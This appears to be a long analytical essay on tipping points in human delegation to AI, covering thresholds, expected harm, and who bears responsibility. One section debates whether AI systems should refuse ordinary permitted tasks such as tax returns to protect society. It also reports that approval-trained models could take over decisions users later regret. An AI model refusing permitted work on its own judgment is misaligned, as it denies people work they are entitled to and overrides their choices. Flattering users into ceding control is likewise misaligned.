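Groups found it harder to act on bad news. In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, a follow-up with 750 people, Hurlstone, White and Newell told some groups halfway through that they would need about 150 tokens instead of about 100. Only 28% of groups reached 150 after a moderately precise warning and 36% after a very precise one, compared with 64% of groups that knew from the start that they needed 150. The warned groups had spent five rounds aiming too low and needed to contribute nearly the maximum in every remaining round.

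### Agreements to limit delegation

Suppose accounting firms want to keep enough manual work going to train the next generation. If they knew that training would collapse once AI did more than 60% of the work, they could agree on how to divide up the remaining 40%, and each firm would see that breaking the agreement could end training for all of them. But if the threshold could be anywhere from 40% to 80%, each firm could hope that its own extra delegation would make no difference.

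Real firms would be in a worse position than the students, who knew that a threshold existed and were given the odds. A firm that profits from delegating could reasonably question whether there is a threshold at all. Still, Hurlstone and colleagues cite evidence that people cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when they face none.

Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that when fear of the threshold is too weak, an agreement needs its own penalties. Their example is the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer and uses trade restrictions to enforce its limits. A professional body could set a limit of 50% and suspend any firm that exceeded it, wherever the true threshold lay. The limit would be somewhat arbitrary, but every firm would know what it was.

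The firms should also renew their pledges when the evidence changes. In the follow-up experiment, the pledges that groups made at the start did not predict what they eventually contributed, but those they made halfway through generally did.

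## Does one more act of delegation matter?

Suppose no agreement limits delegation, and an accountant must decide for herself whether to hand her work to AI. If enough people delegate, society may lose skills or control that it cannot easily recover. But it seems to make no difference whether 700,000 people delegate or 700,001, so she might as well enjoy the benefits. Everyone else can reason the same way, and if they all delegate as a result, the harm happens.

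The puzzle is hard for anyone who judges acts by their results, because the million acts together are clearly harmful, yet no single one seems to make things worse. *Do I Make a Difference?* (Kagan, 2011) gives the example of a village that lives off a small lake. Catching one extra fish makes no difference to the stock, but if several dozen villagers each take one extra, the fish population crashes.

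### One unit of expected harm

Kagan replies that one extra fish sometimes makes a difference. The stock can survive losing a certain number of fish, but losing one more makes it crash. A villager who takes an extra fish will almost certainly do no harm, but she has a small chance of ruining the village. Derek Parfit reasoned similarly about voting in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), and Kagan extends the argument to all harms of this kind.

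Suppose that a million accountants each decide once whether to delegate. If the number who delegate reaches a threshold, society suffers a million units of harm, and otherwise it suffers none. Nobody knows where the threshold is, and it is equally likely to be any number from one to a million. Then

Expected harm of one act = (1 ÷ 1,000,000) × 1,000,000 = 1 unit

On this argument, an accountant should delegate only if the benefits to her and her clients exceed one unit. She may not want to follow this advice, because she bears only a tiny share of that one unit of harm, which is spread over everyone, while she and her clients keep all of the benefit.

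Kagan points out that whether one person makes a difference depends on the final total, not on who reaches the threshold. Suppose the harm occurs once 650,000 accountants delegate. If exactly 650,000 delegate, any one of them, including the first, could have prevented the harm by refusing. If 700,000 delegate, none of them could have prevented it alone, because if the 650,000th had refused, the next accountant to delegate would have brought the total to 650,000.

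### What if the threshold is far away?

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, objects that people often know too much for this calculation to work. In Budolfson's example, Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and sells between 14,000 and 16,000 of them. If he sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. A customer who knows these facts can be almost certain that her purchase won't trigger a larger print run. The expected effect of buying one T-shirt is therefore close to zero, even though a large enough rise in sales would cause Richard to print thousands more.

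The chance of tipping a system depends heavily on how far it is from the threshold. Suppose the accountants learn that their threshold lies somewhere between 600,000 and 700,000. The expected harm of one act, in units, then depends on how many people end up delegating:

| Final number of delegators | Threshold could be anywhere | Threshold is between 600,000 and 700,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 1 | 0 |
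| 650,000 | 1 | 10 |
| 800,000 | 1 | 0 |

Each act inside the band has a 1 in 100,000 chance of tipping the system, so its expected harm is ten units, while acts outside the band have no expected harm. Kagan accepts that an act is harmless in this respect if someone knows for certain that it will not affect the outcome, but thinks people rarely know this.

This is rare for delegation. An accountant may know that 300,000 people have delegated so far, but she needs to know where the number will stop. If it is equally likely to stop anywhere between 300,000 and a million, the chance that it stops exactly at the threshold is 1 in 700,000. Each act then carries about 1.4 units of expected harm, including the acts of those who have already delegated. The expected harm falls to almost nothing only if she has good reason to expect the number to stay near 300,000. Richard's customers have years of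 steady sales to go by, whereas AI use is growing quickly.

Rapid growth supports a different version of the objection. In *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, Nefsky discusses Budolfson's argument that if one car journey pushes emissions past a threshold, other people's journeys would have done so a moment later anyway. Suppose 1,000 accountants start delegating every day and their total is certain to pass the threshold. One refusal then delays the harm by about 86 seconds. If the million units of harm are spread over thirty years, that delay amounts to about 0.09 units. Refusing would prevent all the harm only if the total peaked exactly at the threshold, perhaps because a new law stopped further delegation.

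These calculations assume that one accountant's decision has no effect on anyone else's. Kagan sets such effects aside but notes that they are often significant and may be decisive. They matter a great deal here, because copying and competition are part of what could create a tipping point. With a loop gain of 0.8, one accountant's decision to delegate eventually leads to five people delegating, including her, which makes the expected harm five times as large. A decision that covers many people, such as an AI company's policy for all its users, also has a much better chance of making a difference.

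If the accountant thinks there is only a one in five chance that a threshold exists, the figure falls from one unit to 0.2. The expected-value argument therefore doesn't establish that she should refuse, but it does show that "one more makes no difference" is a claim about probabilities, and she would need evidence for it.

### When harm builds up smoothly

If the decline is steady, each of the same million acts might do one unit of harm, so no one could excuse her own act by saying that a threshold is still far away. For example, each accountant who stops working by hand might slightly reduce trainees' chance of finding a teacher.

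On Kagan's view, the expected-value argument applies even when each act seems too small for anyone to notice its effect. Kagan considers a torture machine with a thousand switches, each controlled by a different person. No single switch seems to make a difference to the victim, but together they cause agony. Kagan argues that at least one switch must change how the victim feels, because the victim answers "no" when asked about pain with every switch off and "yes" with every switch on. Harm that seems to increase smoothly would then consist of many small thresholds. *The problem of collective impact* (Asker, 2023) reports that Nefsky is not convinced that every case has such thresholds.

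When an accountant should refuse to delegate depends on whether harm grows smoothly or jumps at a threshold. If it grows smoothly, the number of people who have already delegated doesn't matter. Suppose each act of delegation does one unit of harm. Every accountant should then refuse if delegating brings 0.5 units of benefit and delegate if it brings three, whether she is the tenth or the 900,000th.

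With a threshold between 600,000 and 700,000 and a benefit of 0.5 units, the best plan is for 600,000 accountants to delegate and the rest to refuse. This produces 300,000 units of benefit and no harm. An accountant who refuses when the total will stay near 100,000 gives up the benefit without preventing any harm. But the plan depends on everyone stopping at 600,000, which people find difficult to coordinate when they don't know exactly where the threshold is. Early delegation is also less safe than it looks if it makes others more likely to follow.

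When the benefits of delegation are large, going past the band can be better for society than stopping before it, even though every act inside the band looks like a mistake when considered alone. Suppose each act brings three units of benefit, and 600,000 accountants have already delegated. Each of the next 100,000 acts carries ten units of expected harm, a net loss of seven, so together they lose 700,000 units. The 300,000 acts beyond the band would do no further harm and would bring 900,000 units of benefit. Society would therefore be 200,000 units better off going to a million than stopping at 600,000.

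This assumes that the harm is a million units. If the harm is a permanent loss of control, it is hard to say how much cheap accounting would make up for it. Someone who thinks no amount would be enough should reject the trade.

### Refusing after the threshold

Hysteresis means that more people have to stop delegating to undo the harm. Suppose the system tips when 650,000 people delegate and recovers only when the number falls below 300,000. If 800,000 now delegate, one accountant who stops gives up her 0.5 units of benefit without reducing the harm. But if slightly more than 500,000 people stop together, they give up about 250,000 units of benefit and end a harm of a million units. Without hysteresis, only about 150,000 people would have to stop to end the harm.

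*When is inefficacy objectionable?* (2020) argues that the strongest reasons for thinking one person shouldn't bother changing her behaviour are equally reasons for the group not to bother. In this example, that holds for a group of 1,000 accountants, who would be as powerless as one, but not for a group of 500,001. An accountant past the threshold may therefore do more good by persuading others to sign a pledge that takes effect only when enough people have signed than by quietly giving up her own software.

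Her lone refusal is worth something if a wider return is possible. Suppose there is a 10% chance that enough people will stop to bring the total within a band of 100,000 around the return threshold, and that every total in that band is equally likely. Her chance of making the difference is then one in a million, and her refusal has an expected benefit of one unit. She can also help by keeping a skill alive for others to learn, as the US Merchant Marine Academy did with navigation by the stars.

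### Helping without making the difference

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to look for a chance of making the difference at all. Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, uses Parfit's example of 10,000 people who each have a pint of water they can pour into a cart for 10,000 thirsty men in the desert. Each pint gives each man about one extra drop, too little for him to notice. Adding a pint still seems like it could help.

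Nefsky argues that an act can help bring about an outcome even if the outcome would have been the same without it. Asker explains that this requires the outcome to be still open when the person acts. It must be possible both that enough people will act to bring it about and that too few will. Asker illustrates this with passengers using buckets to bail water out of a sinking ship. If infallible pumps are about to start, the ship will stay afloat whatever the passengers do, so bailing is useless even if they remove all the water before the pumps start.

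On this view, an accountant has a reason to refuse to delegate her work to AI as long as it is uncertain whether society will tip and the number of refusals could help decide it. She doesn't need to believe that her refusal alone will decide the outcome. This reason disappears if society is certain to tip or certain not to, but it returns after society has tipped if a coordinated reversal is possible. She might also refuse to show solidarity with colleagues who have lost their jobs. Nefsky objects to this kind of answer because a person could express solidarity just as well with a banner. The wish to show solidarity therefore doesn't explain why she should do the work by hand.

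Nefsky's account doesn't provide a way to measure how strong the reason to help is. An accountant who would save ten hours a week by delegating to AI needs to know whether helping is worth giving up those hours. Asker argues that, by Nefsky's own standards, the account fails to give people strong enough reasons in all the cases it is meant to cover. The expected-value argument at least gives an answer, but it relies on invented numbers.

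Nefsky gives a good argument against relying on expected value alone. In *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, Ms. Lavish constantly drives her large car for fun, while Ms. Green lives frugally and occasionally drives to the woods for a hike. If one of Lavish's drives and one of Green's produce the same emissions and the same enjoyment, they have the same expected value. So if expected value makes Lavish's drive wrong, it makes Green's wrong too, which seems too strict.

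The problem is less serious for delegation, because identical acts can do different amounts of harm. Emissions from two cars mix in the same atmosphere, but a tax examiner's skill depends on her own history. In Huang and Vishnoi's model of skill loss, delegating one more case matters more if it pushes her over the boundary between keeping her skill and losing it.

Nefsky (2016), in *The Problem of Collective Impact*, concludes that people have a duty to refrain enough of the time, not on every occasion. This fits delegation well, since an examiner who works every tenth case by hand may be doing her part, even though delegating any particular case isn't wrong. But "enough" is vague, so an examiner who enjoys the time she saves can always find a reason to put off the manual work.

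### The dial that only turns up

That temptation can ruin even someone who has nobody to coordinate with. In *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, Quinn (1990) imagines a man with a device that passes electric current through his body. Its dial runs from 0 to 1,000. Each week he may turn it up by one setting in return for $10,000, but he can never turn it back down. He cannot feel the difference between one setting and the next, so taking the money always seems sensible. At 1,000 he has $10 million and is in so much pain that he would gladly give back all the money to return to 0.

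A single tax office could make the same mistake. Each year it hands another 1% of its cases to AI, saves some money and notices no loss of skill. Agreements with other offices would not help, because the office is harming itself. It needs a reason to stop at some point, even though each further 1% looks harmless.

Quinn's solution is to choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it. The tax office might decide that people will always handle at least 30% of cases. When AI reaches 70%, managers will notice that 71% would save money and do no visible damage. But they could have predicted that when they set the limit, so it is not a reason to abandon it. The exact figure is partly arbitrary, and 25% or 35% might have worked as well. In *Why long-term climate choices are hard to make* (University of Reading, 2026), Luke Elson compares such limits to aiming for eight hours' sleep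 and argues that people should stick to them anyway.

White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, objects that a man who makes no plan and ends up at 1,000 has also gone wrong, though he has broken no resolution. White would judge each choice by the plans it would have been reasonable to make at the start, whether or not anyone made them. By that standard, an office that never set a limit could not defend handing over its last cases by saying it had never promised to keep any. Tenenbaum and Raffman locate the mistake in the whole series of choices. An author must type on many days to write a book, but may not need to type on any particular day. Likewise, an office can fail to preserve its skills even if no single year's handover was the mistake.

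A defender of standard choice theory can also argue that one of the steps is a mistake, as Budolfson (2024) sets out in *Rationality, Choice Theory, Self-Torture, and Coherence*. Each further $10,000 is worth less to a man as he gets richer, while the pain keeps growing. At some setting, the added pain must therefore outweigh the added money, just as more pollution does society more harm than good beyond some level. The best place to stop is just before that setting.

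But Budolfson doubts that anyone could identify this setting at the start. The man would have to live with the pain and the money to learn how they compare, and by then he might have gone too far. The tax office has the same difficulty, and its AI keeps changing, so a percentage that is sensible this year could be badly wrong in five years. A limit based on what the office wants to preserve would stay sensible for longer. For example, the office could stop handing over cases if fewer than 20 examiners could still build a case without AI. New evidence about how fast examiners lose their skills would justify changing that number, but the small difference between 19 and 20 would not.

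How cautious the limit needs to be depends on whether the office can recover from delegating too much. If skill declines smoothly and recovers easily, the office can go slightly past the best level, notice the damage and hand some cases back to people. If there is a tipping point, the office has to stop early enough to allow for errors in its estimate of where that point is. Quinn's man can try every setting at the start of each week before choosing one. The office could run a month's trial in which AI handles every case, but it would learn little about a loss of skill that takes years to appear.

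The self-torturer feels the pain he is paid to accept, but a manager who hands another 1% of cases to AI may take credit for the savings and retire before the office needs the skill its staff have lost. A limit that the manager alone can change therefore offers little protection.

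## When should an AI system refuse to take over a task?

The supplier of a tax office's AI system could build in a limit on delegation, so the limit need not depend on the office's manager. If the office tried to hand over the last of its fraud cases, the system would decline them or return every fifth case to an examiner.

AI systems already refuse to explain how to make nerve gas. Working on a fraud case is different because nothing is wrong with the task itself. Any reason to refuse it would have to come from the effects on the people who stop doing such work, or on everyone else once enough of them have stopped.

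### One rule, many users

Unlike an accountant who delegates a task, whoever sets an AI system's behaviour decides for all its users at once, because every copy of a model responds to similar requests in much the same way. For this reason, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which the AI company Anthropic uses to train its model Claude, suggests that the model imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and look for the response that would be best across all of them.

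A rule can do harm even when no single act it permits makes a difference. Suppose again that society suffers a harm of a million units once the number of delegators reaches some threshold between 600,000 and 700,000. Already, 550,000 accountants delegate to other systems, and another 200,000 want to use a new one. If the new system accepts them all, the total reaches 750,000 and the harm is certain. Each of the 200,000 can truthfully say that the harm would have happened without her, because 749,999 is also too many. The supplier can't say the same, because turning them all away would have kept the total at 550,000.

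If each accountant gains three units by delegating, accepting all 200,000 brings 600,000 units of benefit and a million of harm. The best rule would accept 50,000 accountants and refuse the other 150,000, for a gain of 150,000 units. To follow it, the supplier would have to know how many accountants can delegate before the danger begins and find a fair way to choose the 50,000.

None of this information appears in a single conversation. A model helping an accountant with her tax return can't see how many others have stopped preparing theirs. The supplier has usage records only for its own product, but a government could collect figures from every supplier. People with those figures are therefore better placed to set a limit that depends on total reliance than a model judging each conversation separately.

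### What the user can consent to

Suppose the accountant knows that she will forget how to prepare returns by hand, and wants to delegate anyway. Refusing the task to protect her from the consequences of her own choice would be paternalism. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society may coerce an adult only to prevent harm to others. On this view, she may let her skill lapse.

Mill did allow people to stop a man from stepping onto a bridge that he does not know is unsafe, since he does not want to fall into the river. Some AI users are also unaware of a risk. The Turkish pupils who copied a chatbot's answers did not notice that they were learning less. But a warning would fix this, and the user could still choose to go ahead. Mill also thought that nobody should be free to sell himself into slavery, because he would be using his freedom to give up all of it. Someone who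 forgets how to do tax returns gives up far less, although a person who permanently handed over all her decisions would come closer.

The accountant's consent covers only the loss of her own skill. A trainee who can no longer find a teacher has not consented, and neither have the clients who will have nobody to turn to if the AI fails. Even if all million accountants choose to delegate, that does not mean they accept a country where nobody has the skill. People can also buy a product without approving of everyone having it, as Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues found in their study of parents.

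Harm to others is not always enough reason to refuse. People who shop at a supermarket help to close the village grocer, which hurts neighbours who have no car, yet hardly anyone thinks the supermarket should turn customers away. A refusal is easier to defend if the harm would be serious and hard to undo, and if refusing would prevent it.

### What developers' rules say

Askell and colleagues judge reliance mainly by the user's own interests. They ask Claude to respect "the user's right to make decisions about things within their own life and purview", and to care about users' long-term flourishing "without being paternalistic". They consider reliance acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn programming, but someone who has said she wants to improve should get help learning. They also warn that being unhelpful is never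 "trivially 'safe'".

Claude's guidelines also cover some harms to society. For example, Claude should refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, because such seizures have always needed many people's cooperation, and an AI can refuse to cooperate just as a soldier can refuse to fire on a crowd. But for everyday work, the test is still whether the user would endorse her own reliance on Claude. This test doesn't cover cases where a million users would each endorse their own reliance but the combined effect would leave society worse off.

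In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. The revised document is organised around five values, including human agency (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

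That could be a reason to leave some work to the user. But the new Spec warns against a model that acts on its own view of what is good for people. A passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), says that a model undermines human agency if it privately decides "what future society should choose". The model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but the decision remains hers. The reason, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), is that the company aims to benefit humanity but does not want its models to pursue that goal autonomously.

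One possible basis for refusal is a red line in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which rules out using the company's models to undermine human autonomy or erode participation in civic processes. Mowshowitz reports that the Spec's red lines are unchanged. This one plainly covers a campaign to stop people from voting, but it is much less clear that it covers a million tax returns that people hand over willingly. Published rules also only describe how a company wants its models to behave. 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Reuters report, notes that OpenAI's current models do not yet fully meet the new Spec.

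Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its models in September 2026. The magazine THE Journal reported that the draft ranks human control above finishing a task. It requires models to accept shutdown, and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. These provisions guard against an AI that resists its operators, but an AI that obediently did all of a tax office's work would still satisfy them, even as the staff lost their skills.

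None of these provisions specifies how heavily society must rely on AI before a model should decline ordinary work, or who should decide that.

### Disempowerment in Claude conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how often AI help could already leave individual users with less control over their own lives. The study used privacy-preserving software to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude. It counts a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions do not fit her values. Because only single conversations could be analysed, not what people did afterwards, the study mostly rates the potential for disempowerment.

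Severe potential for distorted beliefs, the most common severe form of disempowerment potential, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. About one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, which makes disempowerment more likely. The problem was concentrated in conversations about personal subjects such as relationships and health. Some users sent messages the AI had drafted and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". These rates are low, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would still have up to 100,000 severe cases a day.

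Moderate or severe potential also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations that users gave feedback on. Sharma and colleagues are unsure why. The kind of people who give feedback may have changed, or people may have come to trust AI more.

Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. A developer that trains a model to win approval could therefore teach it to take over decisions that users will later wish they had kept. Even a scoring model that Anthropic trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes gave the more disempowering response a higher score. But Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings might also mean that many people simply like to defer.

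The study barely addresses tipping points in delegation. The researchers did not measure collective disempowerment, and their definition of disempowerment leaves out most skill loss. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS does not count as disempowered, and neither would an accountant who knowingly delegates every return. Sharma and colleagues do suggest that, across society, more and more important work could drift away from what anyone wants if teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone but produce work that no longer reflects their human members' values.

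The findings better support a narrow kind of refusal for the user's own sake. If a man asks the system to write a message ending his marriage, it might first ask what he wants to say. That would hardly be paternalistic, since he may not have decided yet.

### Would refusing do more good than harm?

The best argument for refusing on society's behalf is that it could solve a problem users cannot solve alone. An accountant might be willing to delegate less if her rivals did the same, but she cannot make them. If a widely used AI system handed back a fifth of each user's cases, reliance would fall for all its users at once, and none of them would lose clients to another user of the same system. The limit would also apply in offices where managers had dropped their own limits.

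Refusal works only if few enough people switch to another system. Refusing all 200,000 accountants in the example is certain to prevent the harm only if no more than a quarter of them switch. If three quarters do, the total reaches 700,000 and the harm happens anyway. The supplier has lost those customers without protecting anyone, and may have sent them to a system with weaker safeguards.

Refusal also gives up a definite benefit to prevent a harm that may be imaginary. If everyone accepted the refusal, the 200,000 accountants would lose 600,000 units of benefit. The possible harm is a million units, so refusing them all is better than accepting them all only if there is more than a 60% chance that the threshold exists. The evidence so far doesn't justify nearly that much confidence. A supplier that thought the harm could be a permanent loss of control might put it at far more than a million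 units and refuse even if the threshold were much less likely to exist, but the same reasoning could justify refusing almost anything.

Refusals would also hurt some people more than others. A wealthy trader whose AI declined to prepare her tax return could pay an accountant, but a trader who reads poorly and has no money to spare might miss the deadline and be fined. The system could make exceptions for people in need, but it would have to either believe whatever they said or ask for proof of illness or poverty.

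Refusals also raise the question of who is entitled to decide. If suppliers refused tasks to protect society, a few companies that voters could not remove would be choosing which skills a country keeps. This would reduce people's joint control over their society, which the refusals were supposed to protect. Accepting every task also affects which skills survive, because a company that offers to do everyone's accounts changes what accountants will be able to do in twenty years. But in that case people each choose for themselves, and their government can still overrule the result.

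Training a model to refuse could also have side effects. Askell and colleagues worry that a narrow rule can change a model's behaviour far beyond the cases it was written for. For example, a model that learns to recommend professional help whenever a user raises an emotional topic, even when this does not help, might come to put protecting itself ahead of the user's needs. Similarly, a model trained to refuse to prepare tax returns could become less willing to help with medical questions.

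### Before, near and after a threshold

When reliance is far below any plausible threshold and likely to stay there, refusing a task on society's behalf prevents nothing. The supplier can do more good by measuring how well its customers' staff work without AI, as a baseline for later comparison. But it should consider where reliance will be after a product launch, not only where it is now. An update that reaches every tax office in a country on the same day could move them from well below a threshold to well above it.

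Refusal helps most near the threshold, but warning signals are unreliable, so the supplier may not know when the threshold is near. It could slow the handover without stopping it, for instance by taking on a new kind of case in a few offices at a time. This would give staff time to retrain and leave some offices that could still teach the others. If the system refuses any step outright, it should be the one that would be hardest to reverse. For example, it could keep drafting case reports but decline to replace the last team of examiners who can build a case without it.

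Past the threshold, refusal can hurt people who can no longer do without the system. If the AI at a tax office stopped processing refunds, some families would be short of rent within days. In the model by Frigerio and colleagues, if skill has a half-life of 60 days, people with no skill left would regain half of full skill after 60 days of practice and three quarters after 120. An office that lost its AI overnight would therefore lose about 87 days' worth of work while its examiners relearned the job. If examiners instead worked by hand all day and the AI finished whatever they could not, the office would lose no work and the examiners would get just as much practice.

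After a population has tipped into dependence on AI, a partial refusal could leave people poorer but just as dependent. In the simple version of the model, a population that tips at an AI benefit of about 0.925 returns only when the benefit falls to about 0.325. If the AI declined a third of its work, and this cut the benefit by a third, the benefit would still be about 0.62, too high for people to return. In the version where people keep their own skills, the same cut would be enough to bring them back, but that result depends on the version's questionable rule of imitation.

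Refusing a new task harms nobody who was already managing without the AI system, but if the system abandons the task later, people may have no other way to get it done. So a supplier that wants to withdraw from work people depend on should first agree a date with them and make sure somebody else can do it.

### Hints and reserved practice

An AI system can also do only part of a task. It might ask the user to attempt an answer first, or it might offer hints. The tutor in the Turkish trial gave hints and did not lower pupils' exam results.

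In Frigerio and colleagues' model, help of this kind raises the share of skill that people keep even if they use AI all the time. With the model's usual amount of random switching, the share they must keep to remove the tipping point is

Retention needed = 1 − (1 + ρ) × (c + 0.016)

Here c is the strength of crowding, and ρ is higher when people stick with one way of working for longer.

| Strength of crowding (c) | Retention needed if people switch constantly (ρ = 0) | Retention needed if choices last about 90 days (ρ = 1) |
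|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 73% | 47% |
| 0.10 | 88% | 77% |
| 0 | 98% | 97% |

The bottom row applies to tax returns, because people don't value them for originality. Hints would have to preserve almost all of an accountant's skill to remove the tipping point. Hints that preserved less would still be useful, because they would narrow the range of conditions under which both stable states exist.

Giving hints instead of doing the task also suits pupils better than customers. A trader whose tax return is due at midnight wants it finished, and if her AI will only coach her, she will probably switch to one that will do it.

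Reserved practice means that people do a fixed share of their tasks without AI. *The enrichment paradox* simulates this with an AI at 90% of expert ability. People start with a skill of about 0.8, which falls to 0.16 with no reserved practice, 0.22 with 10%, 0.31 with 20%, 0.42 with 30% and 0.53 with 40%. The paper's headline result is that 20% practice preserves 92% more skill than none, but people still lose more than half of the skill they started with. The paper treats a population as resilient at a skill of 0.5, which takes about 40% practice, or two days in a five-day week.

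The model by Huang and Vishnoi gives different figures. In it, people who do 20% of tasks themselves and delegate the rest settle at a skill of 0.33 if they forget slowly (Δ = 0.5) and 0.11 if they forget fast (Δ = 2). A limit on delegation removes the tipping point only if it is strict enough to keep everyone on the safe side of the boundary. If people forget fast, they would have to do more than two thirds of their tasks themselves with an AI whose skill is 0.5, and more than 89% with an AI whose skill is 0.8, which would mean hardly using it.

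Huang and Vishnoi also test ways to get people to choose to delegate less. If people cut back twice as fast whenever they find that they outperform the AI, more starting positions become safe. But the equations imply that this helps only people who are already better than the AI, since only they can find that they outperform it. Employers or teachers could instead penalise AI work that they detect. With fast forgetting and an AI skill of 0.8, even detecting all AI work raises the saddle point only from 11% reliance to 29%.

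None of these percentages is certain enough to write into a rule, because nobody has fitted the models to people who have used AI at work for years. The conclusion that regular practice protects skill is much safer. All the models here support it, as does the evidence that recent practice matters most for pilots' manual flying. *The enrichment paradox* notes that the US Federal Aviation Administration already recommends that pilots fly by hand more during quiet parts of a flight. An office could start with 20% and raise the share if its examiners still got worse.

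### Human routes and laws

A firm that voluntarily keeps some work for people to practise on has higher costs than its rivals, so voluntary schemes may not last. A law can bind every firm and every supplier in a country, which makes it much harder to get around a limit on AI use by switching to another AI system. For example, a parliament could require accountants to prepare some tax returns by hand to keep their licences, or require the tax office to keep a telephone line staffed by people.

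A guaranteed option to deal with a human helps people who cannot or will not use AI, and gives the staff who provide it a reason to stay in practice. Since 2018, European Union data protection law has let people ask for human intervention in some fully automated decisions. Such a right preserves officials' skills if they work through the whole case, but not if they just read the AI's summary and sign it.

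There are good reasons to prefer law to a supplier's own refusals, as long as the legislature can still judge the matter without depending on AI for all its analysis. A legislature can hear from the people a rule would harm, compensate those who lose most, and change the rule if it turns out badly. Voters can also remove legislators who get it wrong. However, laws are slow, and a legislature could easily choose the wrong percentage or protect a skill that nobody needs any more.

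Refusal could be a way to enforce a public decision. Some photocopiers and image-editing programs refuse to reproduce banknotes, using detection technology that central banks developed. The customer may have an innocent purpose, but the refusal protects everyone who uses money, and the companies did not have to decide for themselves what the public interest required. Similarly, if a parliament or professional body decided that human examiners should handle a fifth of tax cases, an AI system could return every fifth case to an examiner. This rule would be harder to enforce than the ban on copying banknotes, because machines can recognise a pattern on a banknote, but nothing in a tax case shows how many others the office has already given to a different AI.

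## Do early or late delegators bear more responsibility?

Suppose nobody refused to delegate in time, and a country's accountants can no longer prepare a tax return without AI. Someone has to pay for rebuilding the skill, and people want to know who is to blame for its loss. The first and last accountants to delegate can each make a case for blaming the other.

Early delegators may know the risk. A firm that adopts AI in 2026, for example, could be one of the first in its country to do so and still have read the warnings published elsewhere.

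### The case against going first

An early delegator has more people left to influence. Colleagues may copy her, and her business helps AI services gain the lead that attracts later users. She would also lose little by refusing, because her clients do not yet expect the lower prices that AI makes possible.

Turning back is easier early on too. In *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, Lambiotte (2026) studies a model close to that of Frigerio and colleagues and finds that skill loss makes it harder to stop using AI. Starting carries no penalty, but anyone who stops has to relearn the work, and the longer she has used AI, the more she has to relearn. With Lambiotte's default rates, and if people reconsider their use of AI about once a week, an expert still has 67% of her skill after two weeks with AI but only 14% after ten. This counts against early delegators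 who kept using AI, since they had the most chances to stop, but hardly against someone who gave it up after two weeks.

Early delegators can reply that they did not know of any danger, that each of them had a tiny effect, and that their example may not have mattered. In the simplest version of Lambiotte's model, a lone AI user among experts attracts a lasting following only if AI earns more than expert work, and in that case somebody else would probably have started the trend soon afterwards.

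That reply holds for one accountant but not for a large employer. Under a wide range of conditions in the model, a single AI user cannot tip a population of experts, but a large enough group that switches together can.

### The case against going last

A late delegator has had more warning, and if the profession is near a threshold, her choice may be the one that crosses it. She may also be one of the few people who could have led the others back to doing the work themselves.

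Lambiotte simulated populations in which 70% of people already used AI. A manual worker's skill raised the chances of a return to manual work about three times as much as the same amount of skill in an AI user, whose skill would keep fading until she switched back. Populations with the same AI use and average skill could therefore end up in opposite states. Everyone eventually returned to manual work if most of the remaining manual workers were experts, but everyone ended up using AI if AI users held most of the skill. An expert who switches to AI at that stage reduces her skill's contribution to a return by about two thirds, even before she loses any of that skill.

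Someone who delegates to AI may say in her defence that by refusing she could lose a job or a service she needs. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, define blame so that it is reduced when avoiding the harm would have required a sacrifice. Knight, in *Climate Change and the Duties of the Disadvantaged*, similarly argues for separating carbon emissions that are hard to avoid from those that are easy to avoid. A trader who uses a chatbot because the tax office has closed its telephone line is in a different position from a profitable firm that delegates to raise its profits slightly, even if both delegate on the same day.

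Some of the pressure on late delegators also came from early ones, who lowered prices and stopped using the telephone queue. But a late delegator who could have refused with little loss is still responsible for her choice.

### Does the order matter at all?

Suppose 100 identical accountants all delegate to AI, and the profession loses its skill once 40 have done so. The fortieth accountant tips the outcome. But the result would have been the same if she had swapped places with the first, so it seems arbitrary to hold her more responsible than the others.

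The Shapley value is a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the people who produced it. It averages each person's contribution over every order in which they could have acted. Each accountant is fortieth in one hundredth of the possible orders, so each gets a share of 1/100, including the 60 who delegated after the damage was done.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner raise a difficulty about blame for overfishing. A single fisherman can do little to save the stock, so he seems hardly to blame, yet the fishermen together could have saved it and are almost fully to blame. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) addresses this by using the Shapley value to divide a group's blame among its members.

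The shares are equal only if the accountants have equal influence. If some delegate only because others did, the same method gives very different results:

| How the accountants influence each other | Share of the first | Share of each from 2nd to 40th | Share of each from 41st to 100th |
|---|---|---|---|
| They decide independently | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| The other 99 delegate only if the first does | 61% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
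| Each delegates only if everyone before her has | 2.5% | 2.5% | 0% |

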